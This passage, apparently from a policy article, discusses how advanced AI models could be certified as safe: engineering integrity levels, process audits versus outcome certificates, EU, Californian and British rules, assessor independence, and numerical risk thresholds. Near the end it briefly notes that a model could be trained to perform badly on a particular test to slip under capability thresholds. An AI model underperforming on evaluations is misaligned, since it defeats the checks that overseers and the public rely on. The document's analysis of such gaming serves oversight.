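| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a level by working out how much protection a plant needs. If the water works would have an overdose every 10 years without a shut-off valve, and the public will accept one every 50,000 years, the valve can fail at most once in 5,000 overdoses, so it has to meet level 3. The standard turns an acceptable risk into a requirement for the valve, but the plant or its regulator still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

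For software, IEC 61508 recommends stricter development methods at higher levels, and nobody runs a program for billions of hours to show that it meets the figure for level 4. Aviation's software standard, DO-178, likewise requires developers to document and trace their work from the requirements to the finished program. Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two 737 MAX crashes don't contradict this, because the MCAS software did what Boeing had specified and the mistake was in the specification.

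### Checking the process or the outcome

A process audit establishes whether a company followed certain procedures, while an outcome certificate is a claim about the resulting risk. At the water works, an auditor could confirm that staff calibrate the chlorine sensor every month. To certify that the yearly risk of an overdose is at most 9 in 100,000, she would also need evidence about the pump, the flow and the tank.

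Process audits are much easier to carry out, and they can reveal carelessness before anyone gets hurt. They are also good evidence about outcomes in industries with long experience of which procedures work, such as aviation. Developers of advanced AI don't have that experience yet, so a company could follow inadequate safety procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks from its models under Californian and EU law. It draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor could use such a standard to check whether OpenAI has suitable policies and follows them, but not to establish how likely a catastrophe is.

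### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. Levy and Perl cite legal research that found providers largely certify themselves. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

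A separate Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts disagree about what it is. Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had produced a risk estimate without knowing whether the method was good or the risk was low enough.

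California has gone further in requiring outside scrutiny. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state recently passed two laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, which is closer to certifying an outcome than to auditing a process. AB 1405 is closer to process auditing. It creates a public register of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

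An assessor needs a standard to decide whether a model is safe enough. In November 2026, a group of experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations, which are not yet law, also include independent testing of companies during training, development and deployment, and state power to order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown.

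The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures concern how a company supervises itself and could make its risk assessments more trustworthy, but they don't specify how much risk the public should have to accept.

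Britain has no law specifically on the safety of advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of risk thresholds and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee concludes that the government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

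Under the committee's plan, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, would provide technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits and could require independent verification, delay a release or suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence. A significant change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

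Like Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate, this plan separates the political decision from the technical one. The committee also wants the public to know who sets the limits, what evidence they use and how others can challenge them. It has not proposed an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which would be much harder to agree on than the need for one.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

Even a technically skilled assessor may hesitate to fail a company that pays its fees and can hire someone else. The Commons committee hopes AI assurance will become a valuable British export. That would give the country more experts, but it might also make assessors compete for business from the same few developers. AB 1405's standards for auditors' independence address part of this problem.

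A company that can choose its assessor can also approach several and publish only a favourable report, which is a problem even if every assessor is honest. If five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it (1 − 0.8⁵) and give the company a favourable report. A public register would help more if assessors also had to record every assessment they started, including those that a company abandoned.

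Independent assessors need access to the system as well. The Commons committee heard that this access isn't guaranteed, and the AI Security Institute also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. An assessor isn't fully independent if the company can withdraw access after an unfavourable result, even if someone else pays for the assessment.

British ministers have since adopted part of this agenda. In December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the prime minister would seek international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. For now, companies' cooperation is voluntary.

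### Should the law set a number?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, compares limits on risk with limits on what AI models can do. A capability threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can write a certain kind of malicious software. A risk threshold would limit the resulting harm, for example to 0.5 additional attacks on hospitals a year.

The risk threshold is closer to what people care about, because the same ability is more dangerous when there are many attackers or few defences. But it is harder to tell whether a model meets it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose experts conclude that a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to level 3 would add 0.2 attacks a year, while one that can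 solve level 4 tasks would add 0.7. The company could then require stronger safeguards for any model that solves level 4 tasks. This is a good compromise as long as someone updates the link between benchmark results and risk when attackers or defences change.

Numerical thresholds also make disagreements clearer. Two people may both call a risk "very low" without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Murray and colleagues add that numbers let people compare AI with better-understood dangers and check predictions against later events.

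A common objection is that such numbers look more precise than they are. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe, and the specific ways one could happen. This is a good argument against asking people for a single probability of disaster, but a weaker one against the hospital calculation, which shows its assumptions and lets readers change them.

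False precision is still a problem when a law turns an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no decision. With a limit of 0.5 additional attacks a year, the AI model in the hospital example would pass on the best guess of 0.2 but fail on the upper estimate of 0.8. If the law doesn't specify how confident a company must be that the risk is below the limit, the company can choose whichever estimate passes. For severe harms, requiring the upper estimate to pass seems safer, although it would delay some harmless models and give companies a strong reason to argue for narrow ranges.

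Companies can also game a threshold through their choice of baseline. Suppose each new model may add at most 0.05 hospital attacks a year compared with the previous model, and ten successive models add 0.04 each. Every model would pass, but together they would double the original risk of 0.4 attacks a year. The SaferAI method uses a world with little or no AI as its baseline, which avoids this problem if the limit applies to the total increase. A company could also divide one large risk into many small scenarios, so regulators would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each scenario.

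Companies can also game capability thresholds and process audits, by training a model to do badly on a particular test or writing procedures that are easy to follow but achieve little. Outsiders can at least criticise a published risk calculation, but only if the company publishes enough of it, and details of the most dangerous attacks may have to stay confidential.

The dispute about values is harder to settle, and no calculation can resolve it. People disagree about how to weigh a medical advance against a small chance of mass death, and those who would bear the risk may not be those who benefit. But refusing to set a numerical limit doesn't avoid the choice, because releasing a model means accepting some risk, even if nobody has estimated it. If ministers set the limit, it could at least be challenged in Parliament.

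Some people think certain risks have no acceptable level. Jackson and colleagues compare proposals for AI "red lines" with the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of setting a tolerable number of deaths. A ban on certain AI capabilities could work without a precise estimate of risk, but inspectors would still need a test for whether a model has crossed the line. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists such tests for loss of control as a research priority, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risks.
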